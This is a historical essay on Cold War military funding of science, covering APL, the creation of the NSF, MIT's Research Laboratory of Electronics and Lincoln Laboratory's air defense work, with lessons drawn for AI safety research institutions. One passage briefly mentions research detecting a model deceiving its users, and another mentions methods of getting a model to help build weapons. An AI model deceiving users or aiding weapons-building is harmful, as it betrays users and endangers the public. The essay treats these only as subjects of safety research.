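The Navy is still APL's main sponsor. Its current contract could be worth up to $10.6 billion and run until August 2032, according to the employment site Built In's *Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL)*. The office of the Pentagon's research chief has a separate $1.75 billion contract with APL that runs to October 2029, according to AFCEA's *Johns Hopkins University Secures Contract for Research and Development*. APL also works for NASA, and in November 2026 it was installing instruments on Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will explore Saturn's moon Titan. That month Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who once held the Navy's top post, became chairman of APL's board, the laboratory announced.

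Long service to one customer let the laboratory keep working on difficult problems. When Berl wrote in 1992, defending ships with guided missiles was still a major part of its work, nearly half a century after Tuve proposed it. The Navy did not have to impose that subject, because Tuve had looked for his next project among the problems of the customer he knew. UARCs also receive no guaranteed funding, according to another presentation published by the National Academies. Most projects therefore need an office that will pay for them, and a question that no office wants answered is hard to study even if nobody forbids it.

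The laboratory used some of its own money to learn how to build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reported in April that a team had trained two models from scratch, with one billion and two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned during training. The team had to prepare one to two trillion word fragments of training text and find ways to prevent sudden failures that can ruin a training run. The laboratory says the larger model performed as well as commercial models of similar size and training resources. Samuel Barham, who led the work, argued that the government needs a "trusted adviser" who understands the whole process and can vet the models it uses.

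However, APL's models are tiny compared with frontier models. Its researchers have learned how training works and where it goes wrong, but not how the most capable models behave.

APL's paid work on AI testing includes a Navy order from February 2026 to test the reliability of AI systems for the Marine Corps' training command. The one-year order is worth $500,000, a tiny sum for a laboratory of this size, according to Govly's *Johns Hopkins Univ Awarded Delivery Order for AI Assurance Testing* (2026). APL also helps the military use AI. Its GenWar Lab applies language models to war games. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and Microsoft’s AI agent orchestrates robotic teams* describes its work with Microsoft on an AI agent that coordinates teams of robots. The laboratory says it can work with companies and remain independent. But if it later had to judge Microsoft's AI for the government, the partnership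 could look like a conflict of interest, and the Defense Department requires UARCs to guard against apparent conflicts as well as real ones.

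## Who should pay for peacetime research: the dispute of 1945–1950 and its effects

When the Navy took over the Applied Physics Laboratory, and the armed services agreed to share the cost of what remained of the Radiation Laboratory, no civilian agency was ready to pay for either. Bush had proposed such an agency in a report to President Truman in July 1945, but Congress did not establish the National Science Foundation until 1950, mainly because its supporters could not agree on who should control it. In those five years military agencies became the main funders of American physics, and they remained so long after the foundation opened.

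### Bush's plan

Bush persuaded Roosevelt to ask him for the report *Science—the Endless Frontier*, partly to head off a rival plan in the Senate, according to the historian Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*. In the report, Bush (1945) argued that scientists had spent five years mostly applying what they already knew to the war instead of working on fundamental problems. The government now needed to support basic research, which seeks to understand nature without a particular use in view. He did not think an existing department could do this well. Departments with practical jobs are under constant pressure to produce results, and he believed that research would always suffer when it competed with operations.

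He therefore proposed a single new agency, the National Research Foundation, to support medicine, the natural sciences and long-range military research. It would also award scholarships. Bush listed five principles that any such program had to satisfy:

1. Funding must be stable for years at a time. Bush wanted the agency to be able to commit money for five years or longer.
2. The people in charge must be citizens chosen only for their interest in the agency's work and their ability to promote it.
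3. The agency must pay outside organizations through contracts or grants, and run no laboratories of its own.
4. The universities and institutes that receive the money must keep control of their own policy, staff and research methods. Bush called this "of the utmost importance."
5. The agency must answer to the president and Congress, with the usual audits and reports.

The fourth principle of Bush's plan would give universities more control than they had under the wartime contracts, in which the government chose the problem. A university would also decide the scope of its basic research.

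The fifth principle was harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. The president would choose nine unpaid members with no other connection to the government, but the members, not the president, would appoint the director who ran the agency. Bush also asked Congress to relax the laws against officials with outside interests so that members could keep their regular jobs. They could not take pay from a profit-making company that received money from their own division of the foundation, but this restriction did not mention universities, so a professor could help govern an agency that funded his own employer.

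Military research would have its own division, with about five civilians and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. The services would go on improving existing weapons, while civilians studied what new science might make possible. According to Kevles, Bush wanted this arrangement because he thought that the military should have limited influence in American life and that scientists outside its control produced better ideas, even for weapons.

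Bush proposed that the government normally receive a free patent license for all its own purposes. This was broader than the defense-only license of the wartime "long form," but the institution that made an invention would usually still own it.

### Kilgore's plan

The rival plan came from Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia. He was a small-town lawyer who admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science, but he had learned how much it mattered from wartime hearings on the nation's technology. Kilgore wanted the government to plan research around social goals, such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to rural areas. He wanted to spread part of the money across the country and to include the social sciences. He also favored presidential control of the agency and public ownership of federally funded inventions.

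Bush opposed nearly all of this. He thought the money should go to the best researchers wherever they worked, and that private companies would turn discoveries into useful products better than politicians could. He regarded the social sciences as little more than political propaganda.

Kevles thinks Bush was largely right that a few very able people make most of the progress in a field. That is a reason to fund those people, but it doesn't address Kilgore's point about geography. If wartime contracts gave a few regions the lasting advantage that Gross and Sampat later found, Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, had good reason to object to a peacetime program that distributed money the same way.

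### The veto of 1947 and the act of 1950

In 1947 six senators from both parties sponsored S. 526, a bill close to Bush's plan. It passed the Senate by 79 votes to 8, according to the National Science Foundation. Both houses then agreed on a final version, but Truman refused to sign it.

In his veto message of August 6, 1947, Truman supported federal funding for basic research but objected to how the bill would have organized it (Truman Library, 1947). The president would appoint 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine of themselves as an executive committee, which had to meet only six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Truman complained that "two layers of part time boards" would separate him from the agency's director. The president could not hold the director responsible for doing the job badly, although the Constitution makes the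 president responsible for carrying out the laws.

Truman also objected that most of the members would work for institutions eligible for the foundation's grants, so people would suspect them of favoritism however honest they were. The same problem had arisen in 1940, when the NDRC placed the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. Truman wanted full-time officials to make the decisions and part-time scientists to advise them. This would have kept most of the expertise Bush wanted without giving scientists the final say.

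JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* recounts that Bush told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people," by which he meant responsible to Congress. He and Truman both wanted an accountable agency, but they disagreed about whether a president who could not choose the director would have enough control over it.

The veto cost scientists little money in the short run. The bill gave the foundation no new research funds, only whatever other agencies transferred to it, and Truman pointed out that those agencies were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research and development. He could wait for a better bill, but waiting was risky for the scientists who wanted a civilian patron, because military agencies were already building up their own research programs.

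Truman signed a new bill on May 10, 1950, according to the National Science Foundation's *Important Historical Dates*. The law set up a National Science Board and a director, whom the president would now appoint. But Bush won on other points. The foundation supported basic research at outside institutions and came to choose projects largely by scientists' judgments of merit.

Some of Kilgore's ideas returned later, including two that France Córdova, a former director of the foundation, describes in a foreword to Bush's report. In 1968 Congress explicitly added the social sciences to the foundation's work. In 1979 the foundation started a program for states that received little research money, after members of Congress complained that a few states got too much.

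### Who paid in the meantime

The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, moved fastest. It was paying astronomers, chemists, botanists, psychologists and logicians, as well as nuclear physicists, before the National Science Foundation existed. The Atomic Energy Commission, also created in 1946, was a civilian agency, but most of its research served nuclear weapons. The three armed services jointly supported MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. The National Institutes of Health expanded into medical research, which Bush had also meant for his foundation.

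The table gives some early budgets. The first figure comes from Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*, the foundation's budget comes from its own timeline, and the rest come from Kevles's later essay.

| Date | What the money covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s | All federal research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission | About $1 billion a year |
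| September 1950 | The National Science Foundation's first budget | $225,000 |
| Fiscal 1953 | Defense research and development | $3.1 billion |
| 1955 | The National Institutes of Health | $81 million |
| Fiscal 1957 | All federal research and development | $3.9 billion |

Each year, federal agencies were spending more than 4,000 times the foundation's first budget. The comparison exaggerates the gap in basic research, because the foundation was just starting and most defense money went to turning prototypes into finished hardware.

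Figures for university physics allow a fairer comparison. In an MIT lecture, the historian Kaiser (2020) summarized fellow historian Paul Forman's data on basic research in physics. Funding grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. Defense agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though the civilian foundation had opened by then.

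Much of the later growth was due to the Korean War, which began in 1950. By fiscal 1953, the defense research budget had more than quadrupled. An earlier and stronger foundation might have received a larger share of the money for basic research, but it would still have had to compete with weapons programs during a war.

### Did military money change physics?

Physicists worried about this at the time. DuBridge, who had run the Radiation Laboratory, described the condition of university science before 1940 as "respectably independent poverty." DuBridge (1955) wrote in *The American Scientist* that science had since lost most of the poverty, but that its independence was "still in the balance." Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that American physicists had spent a high proportion of their working hours on matters related to national security for fifteen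 years.

Forman argued in a 1987 article, *Behind Quantum Electronics*, that military funding had altered the content of quantum electronics research as well as the institutions that did it (Hounshell, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, 1997). Quantum electronics uses the energy levels of atoms and molecules to generate or amplify radiation, as a laser does. A review in La Vie des idées (2022) puts his view more strongly, saying that physicists had stopped trying to understand the laws of nature and taken up technical feats and gadgets instead. The historian Stuart Leslie extended Forman's argument in a 1993 book about MIT and Stanford.

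Kevles and another historian, Roger Geiger, disagreed. They accepted Leslie's evidence that military money had made the two universities grow, but said he had not shown that it changed the direction of research. In their view, the money paid for more of what physicists already wanted to do.

Kevles's best example is particle physics. In 1959 President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million for an electron accelerator at Stanford, which the Atomic Energy Commission was considering. As physicists studied higher energies, their work had less to do with nuclear weapons. Robert Wilson, a leading physicist, testified in the 1960s that accelerators had no direct connection with national defense. The government still had reasons to pay for accelerators. They brought prestige and useful electronics, and if the research did turn out to matter for security, the United States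 would know before the Soviet Union.

A 1959 conference shows why the two sides could disagree about the same events. The Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, a pioneer of the maser (the microwave forerunner of the laser), to organize a meeting on the technological uses of quantum resonances. Its scientists believed these techniques were transforming microwave technology. Townes formed a committee from several research organizations, which chose a name for the conference that began with "Quantum Electronics," according to Physics Today. The Navy picked a subject it found useful, which fits Forman's account, but it left the program to physicists already working on that subject, as Kevles would expect.

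Forman's figures firmly establish how much physics grew and who paid for it. It is harder to tell what physicists would have studied with other money. Kevles and Geiger were right to ask Leslie for that comparison, but their claim that military money merely added to existing plans depends on it too. Defense agencies supplied 96% or more of the funds, so there was hardly any American academic physics left to serve as a comparison.

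Evidence from oceanography supports a more limited version of Forman's argument. The historian Naomi Oreskes concluded that the US Navy's money shaped the content of ocean science, as Watkins and Ohnesorge explain in *Science on a Mission*, a review of her 2021 book of the same name. Secrecy was one cause, because people who aren't allowed to see data may never think to ask the questions it could answer. The instruments the Navy funded were another. It paid for the deep-sea submersible *Alvin* with underwater warfare and rescue in mind, and scientists used it for basic research only later, according to the review.

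These findings are compatible with Kevles's example. A patron can leave scientists free to choose their own experiments and still decide which fields grow, which instruments exist and who may read the results. Kevles wrote that physics flourished and diversified while becoming part of the national security system. The particle physics example contradicts the claim that physicists gave up trying to understand nature, at least if the claim is about the whole field.

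### Two kinds of independence

Bush wanted to protect research by letting scientists control its funding. This keeps an agency with an immediate practical goal from choosing the research questions, but the scientists who award the grants may work for the institutions that receive them. It also requires politicians to give public money to people they can't easily hold accountable, which Truman refused to do.

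Officials at the Office of Naval Research kept control of the budget but let scientists choose much of their own work, because they expected useful results and knew that they could not judge the science as well themselves. Kevles observes that the system worked much as Bush had hoped, even though the military ran it. The Defense Department listened to leading scientists about what was worth studying and gave money to those it thought most capable.

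The RAND Corporation shows how far a patron's need for expertise can protect an organization. RAND began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a contract to give the Army Air Forces "independent objective analyses." By 1948 Douglas's managers worried that the apparent conflict of interest between advising the Air Force and selling it aircraft would hurt the company's sales. RAND became a separate nonprofit with the help of a loan from the Ford Foundation. According to Hounshell, Congress pressed the Air Force in the early 1960s to cut back on consultants, and the Air Force secretary tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it. The secretary's deputy reported that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head."

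Collbohm could make that threat only because the Air Force depended on RAND. Particle physicists lost a similar advantage when the Cold War ended. In 1989 Congress approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, at a cost of $5.9 billion. In 1992, 40 physicists, 21 of them Nobel laureates, sent a letter of protest, but Congress canceled the project the next year. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding it if the country still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union.

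An FFRDC has the kind of independence that the Navy's office gave scientists, since its sponsor controls the money but relies on its expertise. An AI safety center's independence would therefore be most secure while officials felt they needed its advice, and less secure if they came to see its warnings as an obstacle. A foundation governed by AI experts would depend less on any one agency's goals. But many of those experts work for AI developers or own shares in them, so Truman's objection about conflicts of interest would be even harder to answer than it was in 1947.

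## MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, from 1946

Three armed services paid for nearly all of the Research Laboratory of Electronics when it opened in 1946, but its professors planned the research themselves, published their results and trained students on the work. The laboratory is therefore a good test of whether scientists can accept military funding and remain independent.

### From wartime division to campus laboratory

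MIT started planning the laboratory well before the war ended. According to Stratton and Hill, the university set aside money for an electronics laboratory in 1943 and 1944. On August 28, 1944, MIT's president, Karl Compton, discussed the idea with the dean of science and three professors. One of them, the physicist John Slater, envisioned a laboratory of 60 to 75 people, run jointly by the physics and electrical engineering departments. It would work on problems that spanned both departments without replacing either.

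Only the Radiation Laboratory's Basic Research Division stayed open in 1946, under Julius Stratton and Albert Hill. SNAC's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Radiation Laboratory* (2021) notes that people already called it the NDRC Research Laboratory of Electronics. This is probably why the American Institute of Physics dates the electronics laboratory's founding to January 1, 1946. On July 1, the armed services took over the funding from the NDRC, and MIT took sole responsibility for the laboratory.

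Most of the staff had worked at the Radiation Laboratory and brought experience and unfinished problems with them. The armed services handed over surplus equipment worth about $1 million. The laboratory stayed in Building 20, a temporary plywood structure that had housed wartime radar research. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who joined in 1955, remembered visible plumbing and windows that looked ready to fall out.

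By June 1946 the laboratory had about 80 research staff, a little more than Slater had expected. Over 60 other people ran its offices and services, which included a machine shop, a drafting office, a computing service and a workshop where glassblowers helped make vacuum tubes. Few university departments could have afforded all this alone.

### One contract, three services

The Army Signal Corps signed the contract with MIT on behalf of all three services, which together gave the laboratory $600,000 a year. MIT added $50,000. The military contribution was more than twice the National Science Foundation's first budget four years later.

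The arrangement became the Joint Services Electronics Program. *Proceedings of the Anniversary Symposium (40th) of the Joint Services Electronics Program* (Robb and Shostak) describes its purpose as university research of interest to every part of the military. Columbia, Harvard and the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn were also among the first members. Stanford, Berkeley and others soon joined, and by 1986 the program supported 12 universities.

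The 1946 contract paid MIT to keep a whole laboratory going at about the same rate as before, whereas the NDRC's contracts had named a problem to work on. MIT had issued a prospectus of the research in October 1945, months before it began to negotiate with the services. The final report that Stratton and Hill wrote for the NDRC in June 1946 also served as a description of what the new contract would support. The services were therefore buying a program that MIT had designed and already started.

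Each service appointed one member of a technical advisory committee: John Keto for the Army Air Forces, Harold Zahl for the Signal Corps, and Lieutenant Commander E. R. Piore for the Navy. They were to meet regularly with the laboratory's staff and advise on the technical side of the contract. They had no stated power to choose projects, but MIT had good reason to listen to them because they worked for the organizations that funded the contract.

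All the research under the joint contract was unclassified at first, and the laboratory's administrators stressed that they could publish it freely. The laboratory also did secret work under separate contracts. In 1946 this was mainly Project Meteor, a Navy missile program for which the laboratory handled the electronics.

In its founding statement for the laboratory, MIT promised "a continuing flow of competent young men trained in electronics" as well as scientific progress, according to *MIT Research Laboratory of Electronics*, a draft article by the Wikipedia contributor GatheringMoss11. Any MIT staff member or student could use the laboratory for research in the field. Under a special rule, people with wartime experience could work as paid research associates while studying for a degree. Students even found thesis subjects in Project Meteor, because they could study the general problems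 behind it without working on the secret parts. By the early 1960s the laboratory had trained about 300 doctoral students and 600 master's students.

### The first program

MIT organized the initial research into five areas: microwave electronics, microwave physics, microwave communications, electronic aids to computation, and the use of electronic techniques in other parts of physics and engineering. The first two continued most directly from radar. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* describes studies of how cathodes emit electrons, how gases conduct electricity, and how matter responds to microwaves. The last two areas were broad enough to include nearly any research that used electronic circuits.

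MIT moved projects out of the laboratory when they outgrew it. Work on the synchrotron, a particle accelerator, began there because building one was at first mainly an electronics problem. In March 1946 MIT transferred it to a new laboratory for nuclear science, which could support it better. The cyclotron, another accelerator, was due to follow in July.

Stratton and Hill compared the work done by June with the prospectus and judged the agreement "good." They were assessing their own laboratory, but the comparison shows that MIT expected the sponsors to check whether the researchers had followed their own plan.

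### What the laboratory produced

The laboratory's best-known early work was on communication theory. During the war the mathematician Norbert Wiener had studied how to predict a signal and separate it from noise, a problem radar operators faced constantly. After the war he visited the laboratory daily. His former student Yuk-Wing Lee turned the difficult mathematics into methods engineers could use.

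In 1948 a doctoral student, Thomas Cheatham, put the theory into practice by building an electronic correlator. A correlator multiplies a signal by a delayed copy of itself, averages the result, and repeats this for different delays. Random noise tends to average out, but a repeating signal lines up with itself at certain delays and stands out. The method works on any kind of signal, and in 1955 Wiener and two colleagues applied it to brain waves.

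Robert Fano and William Tuller at the laboratory were also working toward information theory, which measures how much information a message contains and how fast a noisy channel can carry it reliably. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published the field's landmark paper in 1948 and acknowledged their parallel work. He moved to MIT in 1956.

The laboratory's research on language moved much further from radar. Conferences on speech led it to form a linguistics group in 1950, according to MIT News' *Research Laboratory of Electronics marks 50th anniversary*. Early work was on speech analysis and machine translation, which had obvious engineering uses. After Chomsky arrived, the emphasis shifted to syntax, the rules for forming sentences. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare traces the university's linguistics department, formed in 1961, to this research.

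Computing also started as a sideline at the laboratory and later moved into its own organizations. Researchers used several important early computers there. In 1963 MIT brought its scattered computing work together in Project MAC, and the MIT artificial intelligence laboratory split off from that project in 1969.

Other results served the military directly. In the summer of 1950, the Project Hartwell study examined how to protect overseas shipping. A team that included Jerrold Zacharias and Jerome Wiesner, both from the laboratory, worked out a way to hide radio messages in noise, an early form of spread-spectrum radio. An eavesdropper would hear only static, but a receiver with the same noise pattern could recover the message. The work began in secret and led to large research programs and eventually to working systems.

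### Was the freedom real?

Stuart Leslie, in *The Cold War and American science*, is the laboratory's main critic. He argues more generally that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017). Open publication does not answer this objection, because researchers may publish everything they find and still spend their careers on questions that interest their funders.

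The early program partly supports Leslie's argument. It covered microwave tubes, waveguides (the metal pipes that carry microwaves), missile telemetry and secure communications, all of which mattered to the military. The services also wanted a laboratory they could call on for expert help in a crisis. In 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the Pentagon asked the laboratory to double its budget and take on applied military projects.

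Wiesner, who directed the laboratory from 1952 to 1961, called it "an almost ideal research environment." He had reason to think well of it, so how it grew is better evidence. The laboratory had five research groups in 1946 and 30 in 1961. Eighteen of the 30 belonged to a communication sciences division that had grown out of one of the original groups. Military advisers are unlikely to have planned for an electronics laboratory to develop a theory of syntax.

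The laboratory's linguists began with speech and machine translation, and Wiener's theory grew out of wartime work on noisy signals. The armed services funded subjects they considered useful, then let researchers take them in unexpected directions. This gave researchers real freedom, but a field with no apparent military use would have found it harder to get started.

The laboratory also depended on MIT having somewhere else to put the secret work. In 1951 many of its military projects moved to the new Lincoln Laboratory, and Hill, then its director, soon followed them. MIT News wrote that the electronics laboratory then turned "completely" to unclassified civilian research, though the word may be too strong, since Lincoln later sponsored some of its projects. Without Lincoln, MIT would have had to refuse the Pentagon during a war or let applied military work crowd its campus laboratory.

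Robb and Shostak acknowledge that the joint program grew and shrank over the years as military interest and funding changed. Splitting the cost three ways gave MIT some protection if one service lost interest, but much less if the whole military did.

### Funding today

The joint program was still funding research at MIT in October 1996, when MIT News called it the federal government's oldest university-based sponsored research program. It is unclear when or why it ended.

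The laboratory now has many sponsors. In the year to June 2025, Defense Department agencies supplied 33% of its sponsored research money, the National Institutes of Health 20%, and the National Science Foundation 15%. Nonprofit institutions, particularly hospitals, supplied another 20% and industry 10%. MIT's *Research Laboratory of Electronics* calls this the most diverse group of sponsors at the university.

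The laboratory could now survive the loss of any single sponsor, but it no longer has the simplicity of one broad contract. In fiscal 2020, according to MIT, it had $43.2 million of research spread over more than 200 projects and services, an average of about $200,000 each. Researchers who depend on many small awards have to keep persuading funders that the next project is worthwhile. The laboratory does have an endowment for discretionary work, whose main source since 2011 has been royalties from high-definition television, which its researchers helped develop.

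### Why it matters that the laboratory never became an FFRDC

Unlike Lincoln, the Research Laboratory of Electronics remained an ordinary part of MIT. Its researchers are professors in academic departments, and no agency sets its mission or decides whether it continues. An FFRDC can do basic research and publish it, but its sponsor can require permission first.

This difference matters for long-term AI safety research. If a team develops a way to detect from a model's internal workings that the model is deceiving its users, other researchers need to test it on different models and look for cases where it fails, and AI companies need to know enough about it to use it. Students who work on it also have to publish to graduate and find jobs. A broad contract with a university suits such research because it may take years to become useful and nobody can specify the result in advance.

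Such a laboratory would be a poor place for some other safety work, because it could not openly publish a reliable way to get a model to help build a weapon, and a company might refuse to give a campus full of students access to an unreleased model. MIT kept open electronics research on campus and sent most of the applied military work to Lincoln, though students could do research at Lincoln while earning MIT degrees. A government that wanted both kinds of AI safety research could copy that division, with several agencies sharing a contract for open university work and a restricted center doing the secret work. It would need to protect the university's share of the money, because in an emergency officials will be tempted to spend it on the restricted center.

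## Lincoln Laboratory and continental air defense, 1950–1958

Lincoln Laboratory, which took over much of MIT's secret research in 1951, exists because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American intelligence had thought the Soviets were still about three years away from having one. Soviet bombers could fly over the Arctic to the United States, which had little that could stop them.

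George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, used his position to visit an Air Force radar station. He was appalled to find equipment from the Second World War and operators with very little training. He wrote to the board's chairman on November 8, and within six weeks the Air Force had put him in charge of a committee of eight scientists, which began meeting weekly in January 1950.

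### Why low-flying bombers were hard to stop

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying plane until it is close. The Valley Committee realized that a Soviet crew could fly high over the polar region, pick up the signals of American radars before those radars detected the plane, and then descend below their coverage. Flying low shortens a bomber's range, but the crew would have to do it for only about a tenth of the trip. The existing radars stood so far apart that a low-flying plane could reach almost any American city undetected.

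The committee's solution was to place many radars close together, but this made the radar reports even harder to combine. At the time, control-room crews marked planes on plexiglass boards with grease pencils and telephoned their sightings to other stations. They could not have kept up with dozens of radars this way during a fast-moving attack. According to Schaffel's *The Emerging Shield* (1991), an official Air Force history, the committee compared the defense system to an animal that was "lame, purblind, and idiot-like". Valley saw little sense in giving it better eyes or muscles if it had no brain. In March 1950 his committee estimated that the planned defenses would destroy about 10% of attacking bombers.

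The "brain" would be a digital computer working in real time, fast enough at processing radar reports to guide a fighter to a moving target. Several computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot. Then Jerome Wiesner of the Research Laboratory of Electronics told him that MIT already had a suitable machine, Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester's group was building for a Navy flight simulator. The Navy was about to abandon it. At a nearby Air Force laboratory, John Harrington had developed an early modem that could send digitized radar signals over telephone lines.

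In September 1950 the committee tested the two inventions together at Hanscom Field, near Boston. A plane flew past an old experimental radar from the Radiation Laboratory, the modem sent the signal to Whirlwind, and the result appeared on the computer's screen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls the demonstration a complete success. The parts worked together, but tracking one plane with one radar was far easier than managing an air battle.

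### The terms on which MIT agreed

On December 15, 1950, Valley had lunch at the Pentagon with Louis Ridenour, the Air Force's chief scientist, and they decided to ask MIT to run a laboratory for air defense. Valley, himself an MIT professor, drafted the government's letter to his own university in about an hour. Ridenour rewrote it in the style of a general, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had signed it by four o'clock.

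MIT's president, James Killian, was reluctant to host the laboratory. MIT had already devoted years to the Radiation Laboratory and other war projects, and some of the faculty opposed more military research. Killian had just refused a Navy request for secret work on antisubmarine warfare because he thought it unsuitable for a university. Ridenour and others persuaded him that an atomic attack on the country was a much greater danger than attacks on shipping. Ridenour also predicted that whichever state housed the laboratory would become a center of the electronics industry.

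Killian asked for a study first, to confirm that the country needed the laboratory and to choose its projects. He also insisted that the Army and Navy have access to the laboratory's resources and findings, which would let MIT also work on the defense of fleets and overseas bases. The Air Force accepted both conditions and agreed to pay most of the cost. Killian wanted the laboratory off campus because he believed secret research conflicted with a university's duty to share its results, and the Air Force built it at Hanscom Field.

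The study, called Project Charles after the river beside MIT, ran from February to August 1951. F. Wheeler Loomis, a physicist from the University of Illinois, directed it, and 11 of its 28 members came from MIT. The members endorsed Valley's plan for a network controlled by a central computer but warned against expecting a breakthrough like radar. *The Birth of SAGE*, a history McMullen wrote for the Air Defense Command, reports that they predicted an automated system could cover one air defense region by the end of 1956.

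Project Charles was a better check on the technical plan than on whether MIT should run a new laboratory. Loomis became Lincoln's first director, and most of the project's other members joined the laboratory's staff. The three armed services had also signed the laboratory's charter six days before Loomis submitted the project's results.

Ridenour had estimated that the laboratory would need about 100 people and $2 million a year. By 1953 it had about 1,800 people, and its annual budget in the 1950s exceeded $20 million. Despite Killian's study, MIT had taken on a far larger commitment than the Air Force first described.

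Lincoln was therefore a product of the Cold War, although Gallo gives it a wartime origin. Still, it inherited a good deal from the Radiation Laboratory. Loomis copied that laboratory's organization, with a steering committee and divisions made up of small groups, and some of Lincoln's first test radars were Radiation Laboratory designs. Loomis's successor, Albert Hill, had worked at the wartime laboratory.

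### Whirlwind and the Cape Cod trials

Whirlwind was fast enough for air defense but too unreliable. It stored data in large electronic tubes, which failed every two hours on average and needed four hours of maintenance a day.

Forrester replaced the tubes with grids of small magnetic rings, or cores. Each ring can be magnetized in either of two directions, which stand for 0 and 1. Two wires cross at each ring, and a ring changes direction only when both wires carry current, so the computer can change one ring without disturbing the rest. Forrester's student William Papian made the first grid, with four rings, in October 1950. The laboratory installed the new memory in Whirlwind in August 1953. The computer then ran twice as fast, its memory failed only about once every two weeks, and maintenance took two hours a week.

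Project Charles had recommended a small trial network before a national one. Lincoln built the trial network around Cape Cod, in eastern Massachusetts. A long-range radar stood near the tip of the cape, and smaller "gap-filler" radars filled in the areas it could not cover. The radars had to be no more than 25 miles apart for their coverage to overlap. They sent their data to Whirlwind over telephone lines. By September 1953 the network could follow 48 aircraft and control ten interceptions at once.

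The first flight tests, from October 1953 to June 1954, showed that the system could detect, follow and identify aircraft. In a later experiment, Whirlwind sent steering commands directly to the autopilot of a B-26 bomber, which completed an interception while its pilot watched.

More realistic trials were harder. Fifty aircraft took part in mock attacks on Boston between November 1955 and January 1956. The defenders sent up 62 fighters, 24 of which made successful interceptions. In spring 1956 the Air Force attacked with up to 32 fast B-47 jets at a time, which flew close together and crossed one another's paths to confuse the computer. Lincoln then improved its tracking and guidance methods, and in 1957 it reported an interception rate of almost 100% when the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity.

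An enemy would have tried to exceed that capacity, so the result provides little evidence of how the system would have performed in a mass attack. Lincoln was also judging its own system. Still, the trials gave the Air Force much better evidence than the 1950 demonstration had, and they exposed problems before the national network was running.

### The 1952 Summer Study

In the summer of 1952, Lincoln brought together about 30 scientists to look for ways to get earlier warning of an attack. The MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias led the group, which included Hill, by then Lincoln's director, and the physicists Isidor Rabi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had both contributed to the wartime atomic bomb project.

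Before the study started, Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter told Killian that the Air Force feared it would "get out of hand." Killian assured Air Force leaders that the study would stay within bounds.

The scientists concluded that the country needed three to six hours of warning. Existing radars could detect a high-flying bomber only about an hour before it reached the coast, and might not detect a low-flying one until it was already inland. With more time, the Air Force could get its own bombers off the ground, position its fighters and warn civilians. The group proposed a line of radars across the far north from Alaska to Greenland, with extensions over the Atlantic and Pacific. It would cost about $370 million to install and $106 million a year to run. The scientists wanted the northernmost part ready by the end of 1954.

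Lincoln had ideas for solving two of the main practical difficulties. Solar disturbances often blocked ordinary long-distance radio in the Arctic, but researchers at Lincoln and MIT had developed a method that worked during the disturbances by scattering radio waves off irregularities in the upper atmosphere. Lincoln also developed a radar that sounded an alarm when a plane appeared, so nobody had to watch the screen constantly and a typical station could run with fewer than 20 technicians.

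Before committing to the warning line, Air Force leaders wanted to test the equipment in the Arctic and strengthen the radars and fighters closer to likely targets. More fundamentally, they believed that the country's best protection was the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would strike back at the Soviet Union, and they feared that the line would take money from its budget.

Air Force officers had often compared heavy spending on air defense to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940. The scientists replied that relying only on retaliation was itself "a dangerous Maginot Line psychology." Ennis Whitehead, a retired general who had commanded the air defense forces, called his opponents "the Maginot Line boys from MIT."

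McMullen writes that the Air Force declined to recommend the report to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense policy. But study group member Lloyd Berkner and a retired general briefed the head of another government board, who took the idea to President Truman and the council on September 24. Secretary of State Dean Acheson also supported it. His chief policy planner, Paul Nitze, had sat in on many of the group's meetings.

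Truman asked the Defense Department to review the proposal, and the department assigned the review to the Air Force. The Air Force team called the line "unwarranted at this time" because it would take money from offensive forces, and recommended more research instead. Truman accepted the research plan but also decided to go ahead with the line. In a classified directive of December 31, he called for it to be operational within two years. By then Lincoln had an order for ten sets of the radars, due on April 30, 1953. *Distant-Early-Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) explains that the Air Force chose that date so the equipment could be shipped to northern Alaska during the summer.

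The dispute became public in March 1953, when the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop accused the Air Force of suppressing technology that could protect the country. In May, *Fortune* published an article by Charles Murphy, an Air Force Reserve officer, which alleged that Oppenheimer, Zacharias and two colleagues wanted a perfect air defense that would make the bomber force unnecessary. Schaffel found no tenable evidence that the scientists had suggested abolishing the bomber force. He also thinks some of them were too optimistic about air defense and wrong to assume the Air Force cared only about bombers.

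President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was cautious. He told reporters that he had never studied the report in detail, according to Time's *Maginot Line of the Air*. In July, a committee under the retired general Harold Bull accepted most of the group's recommendations but gave the far northern line a lower priority and wanted tests first. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August, and in October the National Security Council approved air defense improvements that it expected to cost $20 billion over five years.

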